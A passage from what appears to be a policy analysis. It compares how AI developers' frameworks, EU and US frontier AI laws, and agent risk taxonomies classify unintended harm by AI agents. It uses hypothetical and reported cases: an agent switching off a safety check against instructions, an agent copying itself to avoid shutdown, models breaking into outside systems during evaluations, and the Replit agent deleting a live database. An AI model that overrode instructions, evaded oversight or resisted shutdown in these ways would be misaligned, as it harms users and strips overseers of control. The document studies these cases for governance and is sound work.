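Anthropic accepted some blame for its instructions, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary of the disclosure on a Korean developers' forum. Anthropic thought that clearer statements of the permitted targets and actions might have prevented some failures, but that better instructions could not be the only defense because people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. It also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

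### Measurement without a limit

The companies measure reckless behavior, but none of the three frameworks sets a rate above which a model may not be released. OpenAI and Anthropic do have other safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires new monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by reward) for every model at least as capable as one called Sol, and that the monitoring takes about 20% more computing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's requirement depends on a model's capability, and Anthropic's classifier responds to single attempts, so a model could fail a recklessness test far more often than its predecessor without crossing any published threshold.

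OpenAI may be moving toward a broader condition. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines include investigating "misalignment incidents". This could make reckless behavior a reason to stop training, although the company calls full safety cases an aspiration. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed protection against "misuse and misalignment at scale" as part of releasing a model.

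The companies give general reasons for limiting their frameworks, and some of these reasons apply to recklessness better than others. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. It defines "severe" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most reckless acts by an agent fall far below that threshold. A few might reach it, but one could argue that the risk is not novel, because human operators have also switched off safety checks. Google DeepMind likewise reserves its critical levels for threats that need the most rigorous controls. Its researchers' argument for leaving mistakes out of scope would not justify leaving out recklessness, since they would classify much of that behavior as misalignment.

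Anthropic reasoned in September that the misbehavior in the break-ins was unlikely to arise unless someone had told Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and wrote that its released products had extra safeguards. The October cases weaken this reasoning somewhat because, although much milder, they occurred during ordinary work such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data.

The better reason not to set a fixed limit is that nobody yet knows which rate to limit. Mythos Preview behaved destructively in about a fifth of one set of tests and circumvented restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions in use. These rates measure different acts under different conditions, so the model would exceed a 1% limit on the first and meet it on the second. Anthropic admits that its testing before release did not reveal how severe the misalignment in Mythos 5 was, and it describes building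 tests that predict real behavior as an open research problem. A fixed limit could also reward a developer for choosing an easy test. Still, a company could avoid part of this problem by requiring each new model to do no worse than the last on the same test, because comparing results doesn't require a reliable forecast.

### Behavior D at both scales

If an agent switches off a safety check and the only harm is a lost file, the incident is well below every threshold. OpenAI would probably record it as a low-severity misaligned action. Anthropic could call it persistence, because the agent got around a restriction instead of stopping, or recklessness, if the agent had reason to expect harm. The incident would add one case to the figures in a system card and would not by itself delay a release.

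If the same act brings down a national payment system, the damage might count as severe under OpenAI's definition. The act would still match none of the three Tracked Categories if the agent used only its ordinary permissions. If the agent hacked its way to the check, the cybersecurity category would be relevant, but its threshold depends on the model's skill, not its willingness to disobey. Google DeepMind could consider the case under misalignment if the check helped people control the agent. Anthropic's heading, "misalignment in high-stakes settings", describes the event best. However, the August report considers catastrophic harm less likely from the use of models outside Anthropic than from use inside it, and a payment system would involve outside use.

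## Frontier AI laws and unintended harm

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can leave ordinary errors out of their own frameworks, but lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have also decided which risks developers must assess and which incidents they must report. If an agent's error caused a disaster without criminal use or a loss of control, EU law would probably require the developer to report it and might have required the developer to assess the risk beforehand. Regardless of the number of deaths, the three states' frontier AI laws would usually require neither.

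### Serious incidents in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a "serious incident" as any "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that causes, even indirectly, at least one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
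- serious harm to property or the environment

None of these depends on what the system or its user intended, and one death is enough. Article 3 does not define "malfunctioning", but this matters little because it also covers an "incident". The agent that burned out a power line (behavior B) was arguably working as its designers wanted, so a lawyer could deny that it had malfunctioned, but the event would still be an incident.

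Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, and Article 55 requires the same for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (European Commission, 2025). In its draft guidance on Article 73, the Commission interprets the infrastructure entry strictly. A disruption is serious if it threatens life or physical safety, and irreversible if, for example, equipment is beyond repair or essential data is permanently lost. The burned-out line could count as irreversible. A payment system failure that lasts a day might not, unless the system lost the records of who paid whom.

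### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks in advance. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale.

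Accidents can meet this definition. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions "major accidents" and "disruptions of critical sectors", and lists a model's reliability and autonomy among the factors that influence systemic risk. A developer could argue that the risk is not "specific to" advanced capabilities, because a much simpler controller could also have overloaded the power line. The counterargument is that a power company would not put a simple controller in charge of so much. The recital supports this counterargument, since reliability would hardly influence systemic risk if the only dangers that counted came from a model doing something too well.

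A voluntary code fills in the details. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every company following the chapter on safety and security must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents"
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

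Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the examples they must consider include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure. A separate list of factors that might give rise to a systemic risk includes "lack of performance reliability" and a tendency to hallucinate. A further list includes access to critical infrastructure and using a model for work that does not match its capabilities.

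The Code treats reliability as a possible cause of a systemic risk, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* treats it as a kind of risk. As a result, a company has to assess the risk of biological weapons even if it thinks its model poses no such danger, but it has to assess a nationwide payment failure only if it first concludes that the failure would be a systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues ask companies to interpret doubtful cases in good faith, considering both the probability and the severity of harm, but the company makes the initial judgment.

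Another factor on the list is "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have, or for the legally protected interests of the people affected. This is close to an ordinary negligence standard, applied to a machine. It does not require a hidden aim or a wish to do harm, so it describes the reckless agents in the companies' system cards better than any heading in the companies' own frameworks.

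### Behaviors D and C in the EU

In behavior D, an agent switches off a safety check that it was instructed to leave on, and a national payment system fails. This fits best under the Code's heading of loss of control, which covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The operators could still shut the agent down, but they cannot reliably direct an agent that ignores a plain instruction. The Code lists misalignment as a possible cause and does not require any attempt to escape. One act of disobedience may not be enough to show that people have lost this ability. A high rate of such acts in testing would be better evidence, and developers already measure those rates.

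After the event, the Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

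The deadlines start when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. For D, the two-day deadline would apply if the payment failure was irreversible. Otherwise, the company would have to determine whether anyone died or suffered serious harm because payments stopped. It is unclear how the deadlines would apply to an outage that only delayed a great many payments. Whichever deadline applies, the company must later supply a root cause analysis, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed.

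If D only loses a file, nobody has to report it, but the loss might be a "near miss", a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Companies that follow the Code consider information about near misses when they identify risks, so a lost file could in principle lead a developer to assess the larger disaster before it happened.

The destructive compound (C) fits the Code's heading for chemical and biological risks better than it fits most of the schemes discussed so far. That heading covers accidents and refers to "weapons or materials", so the user need not have wanted a weapon. A developer could not have assessed this particular compound, but it could have considered whether its research system might design something dangerous. If the compound killed someone or seriously damaged the environment, the event would count as a serious incident even though people had to make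 the compound, because the definition includes harm that a system causes indirectly.

### California's list of acts

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and its effective date was January 1, 2026.

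A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. These amounts are far below OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm, and a long blackout could exceed them. But the incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

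- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evading the control of its developer or user

An unintended error by an agent following instructions fits none of these categories. Behavior B would not count as a catastrophic risk even if it caused a blackout that killed a thousand people, twenty times the casualty threshold.

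The omission is odd because the Act's opening findings mention catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", giving hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The *International AI Safety Report* also counts reliability failures as malfunctions, but California's definitions clearly cover only one kind, a model evading control. Grouping reliability failures and loss of control under one heading made it easy to mention malfunctions while legislating only for loss of control.

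The comparison with human crimes narrows the definition further. Murder and theft depend on a person's state of mind, and the list leaves out involuntary manslaughter, the usual charge for a careless killing. A court applying the comparison would have to decide what an AI model knew or intended, or look only at what the model did. Looking only at what it did would make it hard to tell a murder from an accident. Considering what it knew could bring in some recklessness, since California courts treat certain killings as murder when the killer did not intend a death but knowingly disregarded a danger to life. An agent that predicted deaths in its written reasoning and carried on might therefore qualify, but one that was unaware of the danger because it lacked a maintenance record would not.

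SB 53 requires reports only of a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

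Developers have 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A loss of control counts as an incident if it injures even one person, but the Act does not define "loss of control". Almost no event so far has met a strict definition, while a looser one would include many injuries caused by AI agents that disobeyed instructions.

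### Testing D and C against California's definitions

To be a catastrophic risk, D must meet several conditions, the first of which is the amount of harm. A national payment failure could cost more than $1 billion, but the Act counts only damage to property or loss of property toward that amount. "Property" includes intangible property, so money that disappears from accounts should count. It is more doubtful whether sales that shops lost because customers could not pay would count.

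The risk also had to be foreseeable. A developer that publishes figures on how often its agents get around restrictions would have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen one doing so in a bank.

The agent's act must also match an item on the list. D involves no weapon, theft or extortion. Switching off a check with ordinary permissions is probably not a cyberattack, although breaking into another system to reach the check might be. The remaining item is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which has two possible readings. On the broad reading, the user controlled the agent through the instruction and the check, and the agent evaded both. On the narrow reading, a model evades control only when people can no longer stop or redirect it.

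SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including risks from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A prosecutor could argue that this shows legislators regarded D's kind of behavior as a source of catastrophe. A developer could answer that legislators chose different words because circumventing a mechanism falls short of evading control. The broad reading seems slightly better to the extent that the Act is meant to prevent disasters, but the question is open.

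If D does not count as a catastrophic risk, a developer might still have to report it as a loss of control, provided someone was hurt. The entry on deception would probably not apply, because it covers deceiving the developer to subvert the developer's controls, and the check in D most likely belongs to the bank.

Case C is easier, and falls outside SB 53 unless the compound is a weapon. The law does not define "weapon", but the word normally implies that someone intends to do harm with it. If a criminal later used the compound to do harm, the research system would have helped create a weapon, even though its user wanted something harmless. Without such use, the case matches nothing on the law's list, because the system followed its user's instructions and did nothing like a crime. Nobody lost control of the model, only of the compound. The developer would therefore have no duty under SB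 53 to report the event, even if the compound killed thousands.

### New York's abandoned recklessness standard

As first passed, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, covered more unintended harm. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property", caused in one of two ways. The first was through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was through conduct by an AI model, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human committed it. Any crime in the state's penal law could qualify if it required "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence".

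Recklessness or gross negligence was therefore enough for critical harm. New York treats recklessly causing a death as manslaughter, so an agent that knew of a serious danger and ignored it could have caused critical harm without intending to hurt anyone. The condition about human intervention had become stricter during drafting. An earlier version from the New York State Legislature required only that the model act with "limited human intervention".

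D would have been more likely to be covered by this text than by California's. The phrase "rights in money" fits a payment failure, and the instruction to leave the check on would be evidence that the agent had received a warning. A prosecutor would still have to identify a crime. That could be manslaughter if people died because the system failed, but an outage that only cost money would require an offense that covers reckless disruption or damage. C would not have been covered, because nobody is reckless or grossly negligent about a danger that nobody could have predicted. The same is true of B if nothing had suggested to the agent that the line was weak.

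The first text also defined "safety incident" broadly and required developers to report one within 72 hours. The definition included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Even the small version of D, in which a file was lost, might have met this test. The state would then have learned about the pattern of switching off checks before it caused a disaster.

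None of this wording survived. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that used much of California's text. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeals the first version and adopts California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. It keeps the 72-hour deadline but drops the first version's ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

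The amended Act does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage or loss. If the payment failure in D reduced the market value of the country's banks by $5 billion but caused no other damage or loss, it would not reach the $1 billion threshold.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definitions and also sets a 72-hour deadline. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two and gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date of both the Illinois law and New York's amended Act. Identical wording may still produce different results because states define murder and theft differently.

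From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the requirements for its framework and published reports, and those requirements concern catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant without checking how often its agents make ordinary mistakes.

| Law | D: national payment failure | C: destructive compound |
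|---|---|---|
| EU, assessment in advance | Probably covered, as loss of control | Probably covered, as a chemical or biological accident |
| EU, report afterwards | Covered if someone dies, the harm is serious or the disruption is irreversible | Covered once it does serious harm |
| California, Illinois and amended New York | Unclear; depends on "evading the control" and on what counts as property loss | Not covered unless the compound counts as a weapon |
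| New York as first passed | Possibly covered, as reckless conduct | Not covered unless the compound counts as a weapon |

### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The EU's wider definitions may soon be tested. The Commission's AI Office began asking questions after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during evaluations. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Euronews, that the office was investigating both companies. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes an early December Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or slip into January, and that they would be the first under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is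 higher. On December 6, the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Constantin reports that some lawyers dispute that the Act applies. They point to its definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". They argue that if a model was still in development when it broke into another company's system, it was not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act, so the duties attached to such models would not apply to it.

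The exemption is strongest for the unreleased Anthropic research model that entered outside accounts. It is much weaker for any model that customers in the EU could already use when the test took place, because the exemption covers only the time before release. Two texts also weigh against reading it broadly. Samwald and colleagues expect companies to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to complete a full assessment before a model goes on the market. Recital 110 mentions risks "along the entire lifecycle of the model". These passages would make little sense if no duties applied before release. However, the Code is voluntary and a recital cannot override the Act's definitions, so a court could decide that the early duties exist only for models that a company goes on to release.

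A second difficulty is that the break-ins may not count as serious incidents under the Act. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Act's definition does not list cybersecurity, and the Code states that the Act prevails where the two conflict. The Commission might have to show that deleting a company's records was serious harm to property, or that downloading its users' data infringed rules that protect their rights.

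The breadth of the exemption matters more for C, the research system, than for D, the bank's agent. The bank's agent is almost certainly using a released model, so the exemption would not help its developer. The research system could design the destructive compound inside the developer's own laboratory, months before anyone planned to sell the system. If the exemption is broad, the EU's rules for general-purpose models might not apply to C, although the Code's heading for chemical and biological accidents describes it well.

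### Other laws that may apply

Other laws may still apply to an event that the frontier AI laws do not cover. The duties in New York's amended RAISE Act add to those under other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. People harmed by a blackout or a payment failure might sue the developer under product liability law, or the company that used the agent for negligence. The RAISE Act itself gives them no right to sue over a violation and leaves enforcement to state authorities. Energy and banking regulators can also impose their own rules on the companies they supervise, whatever software those companies use.

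These laws suit B and D fairly well. A court can ask whether the power company should have sent its agent the maintenance record, or whether the bank should have let an agent reach the safety check. The developer may reply that the customer was at fault, and the amended RAISE Act expressly preserves that defense. The prospect of paying damages gives the developer and the customer a reason to be careful, but a frontier AI law could go further and require the developer to test for the problem, publish the results or warn a regulator.

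C is also harder for liability law, because the system designed what its user asked for, and product liability rules in many places excuse a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the danger with the scientific knowledge of the time.

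## Risk taxonomies for AI agents

Most risk taxonomies for agents classify failures mainly by what the agent did and whether it had permission, because they serve organizations that usually can't retrain the underlying model or examine its inner workings. A bank that lets an agent use its payment system, for example, can control only which tools the agent may use and which actions need a person's approval. These taxonomies give less weight to the agent's knowledge or goals, which determine the category in Google DeepMind's scheme.

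One advantage of this approach is that logs reliably record an agent's actions but not its reasons. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it does. Some controls also work regardless of why the agent acted. In one of the framework's case studies, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks anything outside them, whether the agent reasoned badly or an attacker misled it. A wrong payment within the limits might still go through.

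### Errors with their own headings

IMDA released the first version of its framework in January 2026 and version 1.5 in May. It names five harmful outcomes that malfunctioning agents can cause:

- **Erroneous actions** are incorrect ones, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date or writing flawed code.
- **Unauthorized actions** fall outside the agent's permitted scope or authority.
- **Biased or unfair actions** treat groups of people unfairly, for example in hiring.
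- **Data breaches** expose sensitive data or wrongly change it.
- **Disruption to connected systems** includes deleting the code of a live product or overwhelming another system with requests.

None of these definitions refers to the agent's motive. A data breach, for instance, may occur because an attacker exploited the agent or because the agent failed to recognize that the data was sensitive. The slowdown that the misconfigured price-monitoring agent caused in another company's service would count as disruption.

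The framework deals with causes separately, much as the MIT repository has separate labels for cause and harm. Its examples of causes are an agent hallucinating, misreading the user's intent, calling the wrong tool, or obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input. They don't include an agent that understands an instruction and disregards it.

The heading for unauthorized actions does cover that agent. In January, IMDA's example for this heading was an agent that acts without the human approval required by company policy or standard procedure. In May, it added "explicit human instruction" to the example. The addition makes it clearer that a user's typed instruction can limit an agent's authority, as a formal policy does.

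IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data its task requires, a principle called least privilege. It prefers limits built into the software, such as access controls that stop an agent from calling a forbidden tool, to limits written in a prompt. It also recommends that a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions.

Dayos, an automation company, applied these ideas to its own IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review every step. None of these criteria depends on why the agent might go wrong. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

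Microsoft's taxonomy has more categories. Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, list 27 ways in which an agent can fail. The project came from Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose members attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, and the first version appeared in April 2025. Several of the failures need no attacker, and four of those can lead directly to a harmful action:

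- **Hallucination.** A laboratory agent invents a melting point that is too high and damages equipment by heating a material to that temperature.
- **Misinterpretation of instructions.** While discussing one record in a database table, a user tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table.
- **Prioritization leading to user safety issues.** The agent puts its objective ahead of the safety of users or other systems. In one example, an agent has the job of adding entries to a database that is nearly full, so it deletes all the existing entries to make room.
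- **Excessive agency.** People give the agent too little direction and set its limits too loosely, so it goes beyond what they expect. A manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has access to every function of the personnel system, dismisses the employee.

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) distinguishes security failures, which damage a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which often harm users or society. A failure can count as a security failure without an attack. Excessive agency is classed this way, although nobody attacked the personnel system in its example. Prioritization is classed as a safety failure, even though its example involves wiping a database.

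Bryan and colleagues also use "misalignment" unusually, listing it among the effects of a failure. It covers cases in which an agent pursues a purpose that its user or creator did not want. Flawed training data or an attack could cause it. Shah and colleagues instead treat misalignment as a property of the AI system that explains the harm.

### Categories that assume an attacker

Many of Microsoft's other definitions require a "threat actor". Bryan and colleagues define "human-in-the-loop bypass", for example, as a threat actor exploiting a flaw in the approval process or persuading a person to approve something malicious. An agent that skips a required approval on its own does not qualify, although the name seems to fit. "Incorrect permissions" likewise describes a threat actor who takes advantage of an agent's excessive access. "Insufficient isolation" is broader and covers any agent that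 affects systems outside its intended scope, but its example is also an attack.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes version 2.0, released in June after another year of testing. The new version added seven categories, including malicious plug-ins, hidden text that misleads an agent reading a screen, and "goal hijacking", in which hostile instructions redirect the agent while appearing to be part of its task. None of the seven is about an honest error. The closest is the disclosure of an agent's internal design, which can happen when someone just asks for it, but Microsoft included it because attackers use the information.

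This emphasis probably reflects the source of the evidence. Red teams imitate attackers, so a year of their reports provides plenty of evidence about which attacks succeed but little about how often agents make errors when no one is attacking them.

Microsoft's new controls are also useful against errors. Microsoft recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could do widespread damage. It also recommends that the software write approval requests from the commands an agent is about to run, instead of relying on the agent's own description. An agent might describe a dangerous step as routine because an attacker manipulated it or because it is confused.

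OWASP, a nonprofit community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, also focuses on attacks. In December 2025, it released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications and updated an older taxonomy of agent threats to match (OWASP, 2025). Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, lists the categories and notes that each comes with attack scenarios and advice on prevention. Some categories, such as "agent goal hijack" and "memory and context poisoning", clearly assume an attacker. An unintended harmful action would most likely fall under "tool misuse and exploitation", "cascading failures" or "rogue agents".

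Two Palo Alto Networks publications describe tool misuse differently. *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* attributes it to manipulated prompts or problems with privileges, while *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* refers to agents using legitimate tools in "unsafe or unintended ways". Only the second clearly allows for unprompted errors. OWASP's own example is an incident involving Amazon Q, a coding assistant. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes that incident as a compromise that turned the assistant into a weapon, but also counts the Replit database deletion among the incidents behind OWASP's list. OWASP therefore seems to have had unprompted errors in mind, although none of its ten categories is named after them.

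Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* defines rogue agents as those that "operate outside their designated scope of control". This definition is broader than the Center for AI Safety's, in which a rogue AI pursues goals of its own. An agent that merely misunderstood its limits could be rogue under OWASP's definition.

### Harm without an attack

The US government's work on agents names unprompted harm more directly. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, asked the public for advice on securing agents (Federal Register, 2026). NIST says the request covers three kinds of risk. An agent may encounter hostile data, the model may be insecure because someone tampered with its training data, or the model may take harmful actions "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The examples of the third kind are misaligned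 objectives and specification gaming, which is much the same as proxy gaming.

The request still treats such harm as a security problem. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes its statement that "uncompromised models" may threaten "confidentiality, availability, or integrity". An agent could do that by deleting a file by mistake. An error that harmed a patient without damaging any data or computer system would be harder to include.

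The notice mentions least privilege as one existing control. Another is "zero trust", a design in which no user or component gets access just because it is already inside the network. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that basic cybersecurity practices still apply to agents but need adapting. CAISI has so far asked questions and summarized answers, so its three kinds of risk are only the outline of a taxonomy.

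The US National Security Agency (NSA) describes five areas of risk in the guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*: privilege, design and configuration, behavior, structure, and accountability. Behavior risks include misaligned goals, specification gaming, and deception. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, which makes any compromise worse.

In February 2026, the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which extends NIST's general framework for managing AI risk. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile argues that separate guidance is needed because methods designed for a single model do not adequately address systems that make independent decisions.

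Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) names four of the profile's risks: oversight subversion, self-replication, collusion between agents, and misinformation that spreads from agent to agent. It accepts that these risks are real but argues that the profile's controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". For example, as the title suggests, a shutdown mechanism offers little protection against an agent that can rewrite the rules for using it.

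### Placing behaviors D and B

In behavior D, an agent switches off a safety check to finish its job, despite instructions to leave it on. Every scheme has at least one heading that could cover this behavior.

| Scheme | Most likely heading for D | Does the heading require an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Unauthorized action | No |
| Bryan and colleagues | Prioritization leading to user safety issues | No |
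| OWASP | Rogue agents or tool misuse | Depends on how one reads the category |
| Berkeley profile | Oversight subversion | No |
| CAISI's request | Harmful action without adversarial input | No |
| NSA guidance | Behavior risks | No |

The agent might have had technical permission to switch off the check. IMDA's framework handles this case well because it distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which depends on its tools and their permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The agent exceeded its autonomy, so switching off the check was unauthorized even if it was within the agent's action-space.

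Excessive agency is a weaker match in Microsoft's taxonomy because it implies that the agent had too little direction, and this agent had a clear instruction. It fits better if "insufficient scoping" includes giving the agent access to the check. The remedy would then resemble Dayos's rule that its agent may not make any security changes.

These headings apply whether D loses a file or brings down a national payment system, although the payment failure would also count as a disruption to connected systems under IMDA's framework. IMDA and Microsoft account for scale in their controls, which require closer supervision of actions that could do more damage.

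Behavior B, the overloaded power line, is harder to place. IMDA's framework has the clearest heading for it, "erroneous action", and the power cut would also count as "disruption". "Erroneous" is a little harsh, because the agent's decision was reasonable given what it knew.

Microsoft's taxonomy has a category for the effect in B but not for its cause. Its list of effects includes "incorrect decision-making" caused by flaws in the information a system used, which describes B almost exactly. But none of its failure modes is simply that nobody gave the agent a necessary fact. The agent did not hallucinate, misread its instructions, put its objective ahead of safety or exceed its role.

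OWASP's "cascading failures" might apply if the power cut spread, but that heading concerns how a failure grows once it has begun. B matches none of the four Berkeley risks that Stanford Law School names. It would fit CAISI's wording about harm without adversarial inputs, though it involves neither of CAISI's examples, specification gaming and misaligned objectives. One could call the missing maintenance record a configuration problem under the NSA's guidance, but that guidance is about insecure configurations, and this one was only incomplete.

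Permission controls do little for B, because an agent that runs a grid must be able to change the load on a line. Rules about reversibility may not help either. Raising a load usually looks reversible, since the operator can lower it again. It was irreversible in B only because the line was weak, and a person approving the command might not have known that.

A control on information would be more useful. In another of IMDA's case studies, the company Cyber Sierra found that its agent gave inaccurate answers when it relied on expired documents. The company linked the documents to one another and recorded their versions and expiry dates so the agent would use only current ones. A power company could similarly make its agent check for a current maintenance record before increasing the load.

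### What action labels leave out

Sorting by action removes some of the guesswork, because an investigator can classify D as unauthorized from the instruction and the log without working out what the agent wanted. Deciding whether an action was erroneous can still require knowing an intention, but usually the user's, which the investigator can ask about.

Microsoft's scheme again takes the system's reasons into account. In two of its examples, an agent deletes data that people wanted to keep. The scheme classifies one deletion as a misinterpretation because the agent misunderstood the word "it", and the other as a prioritization failure because the agent valued new entries over old ones. The logs could show much the same command in both cases, so an investigator would have to find out why the agent issued it.

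Under IMDA's framework, both deletions could be disruptions to connected systems. That classification is enough for someone who has to restore the data and restrict the agent's access, but the two agents need different corrections. One control IMDA suggests is to have an agent summarize its understanding of a request and ask for clarification before acting. This would probably have saved the table that the first agent deleted, but an agent that understands an instruction and intends to ignore it could still summarize it perfectly.

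The same label can also cover behaviors that are not equally dangerous. Behavior E, in which an agent copies itself to another server to avoid shutdown, is an unauthorized action like D. The Berkeley profile classifies E as self-replication and D as oversight subversion, but these headings also describe what an agent did rather than why. An agent might copy itself because it thought it was making a routine backup.

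Permission is an even poorer guide when an agent does harm without exceeding its authority. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, warned CAISI about a "synthetic insider threat", an agent that uses legitimate access to pursue misaligned objectives. Conventional security tools may not detect it, because every step is authorized. For example, a purchasing agent could favor one supplier for months. This would fit under IMDA's heading for biased actions, but someone would have to compare the orders to discover the bias.

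An organization that uses someone else's model may be unable to investigate further. A bank could record the break-ins by both Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 as unauthorized actions, but it would probably need Anthropic's help to learn that better information restrained Opus 4.7 much more than Mythos 5.

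## The Replit database deletion under each taxonomy

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to make no changes. Outsiders can establish what the agent did but not why, and most of the public evidence comes from the customer's posts on X. Nobody is known to have attacked the agent, and nothing suggests that it was seeking power, but published classifications of the incident range from a lack of capability to a rogue agent.

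### Nine days of vibe coding

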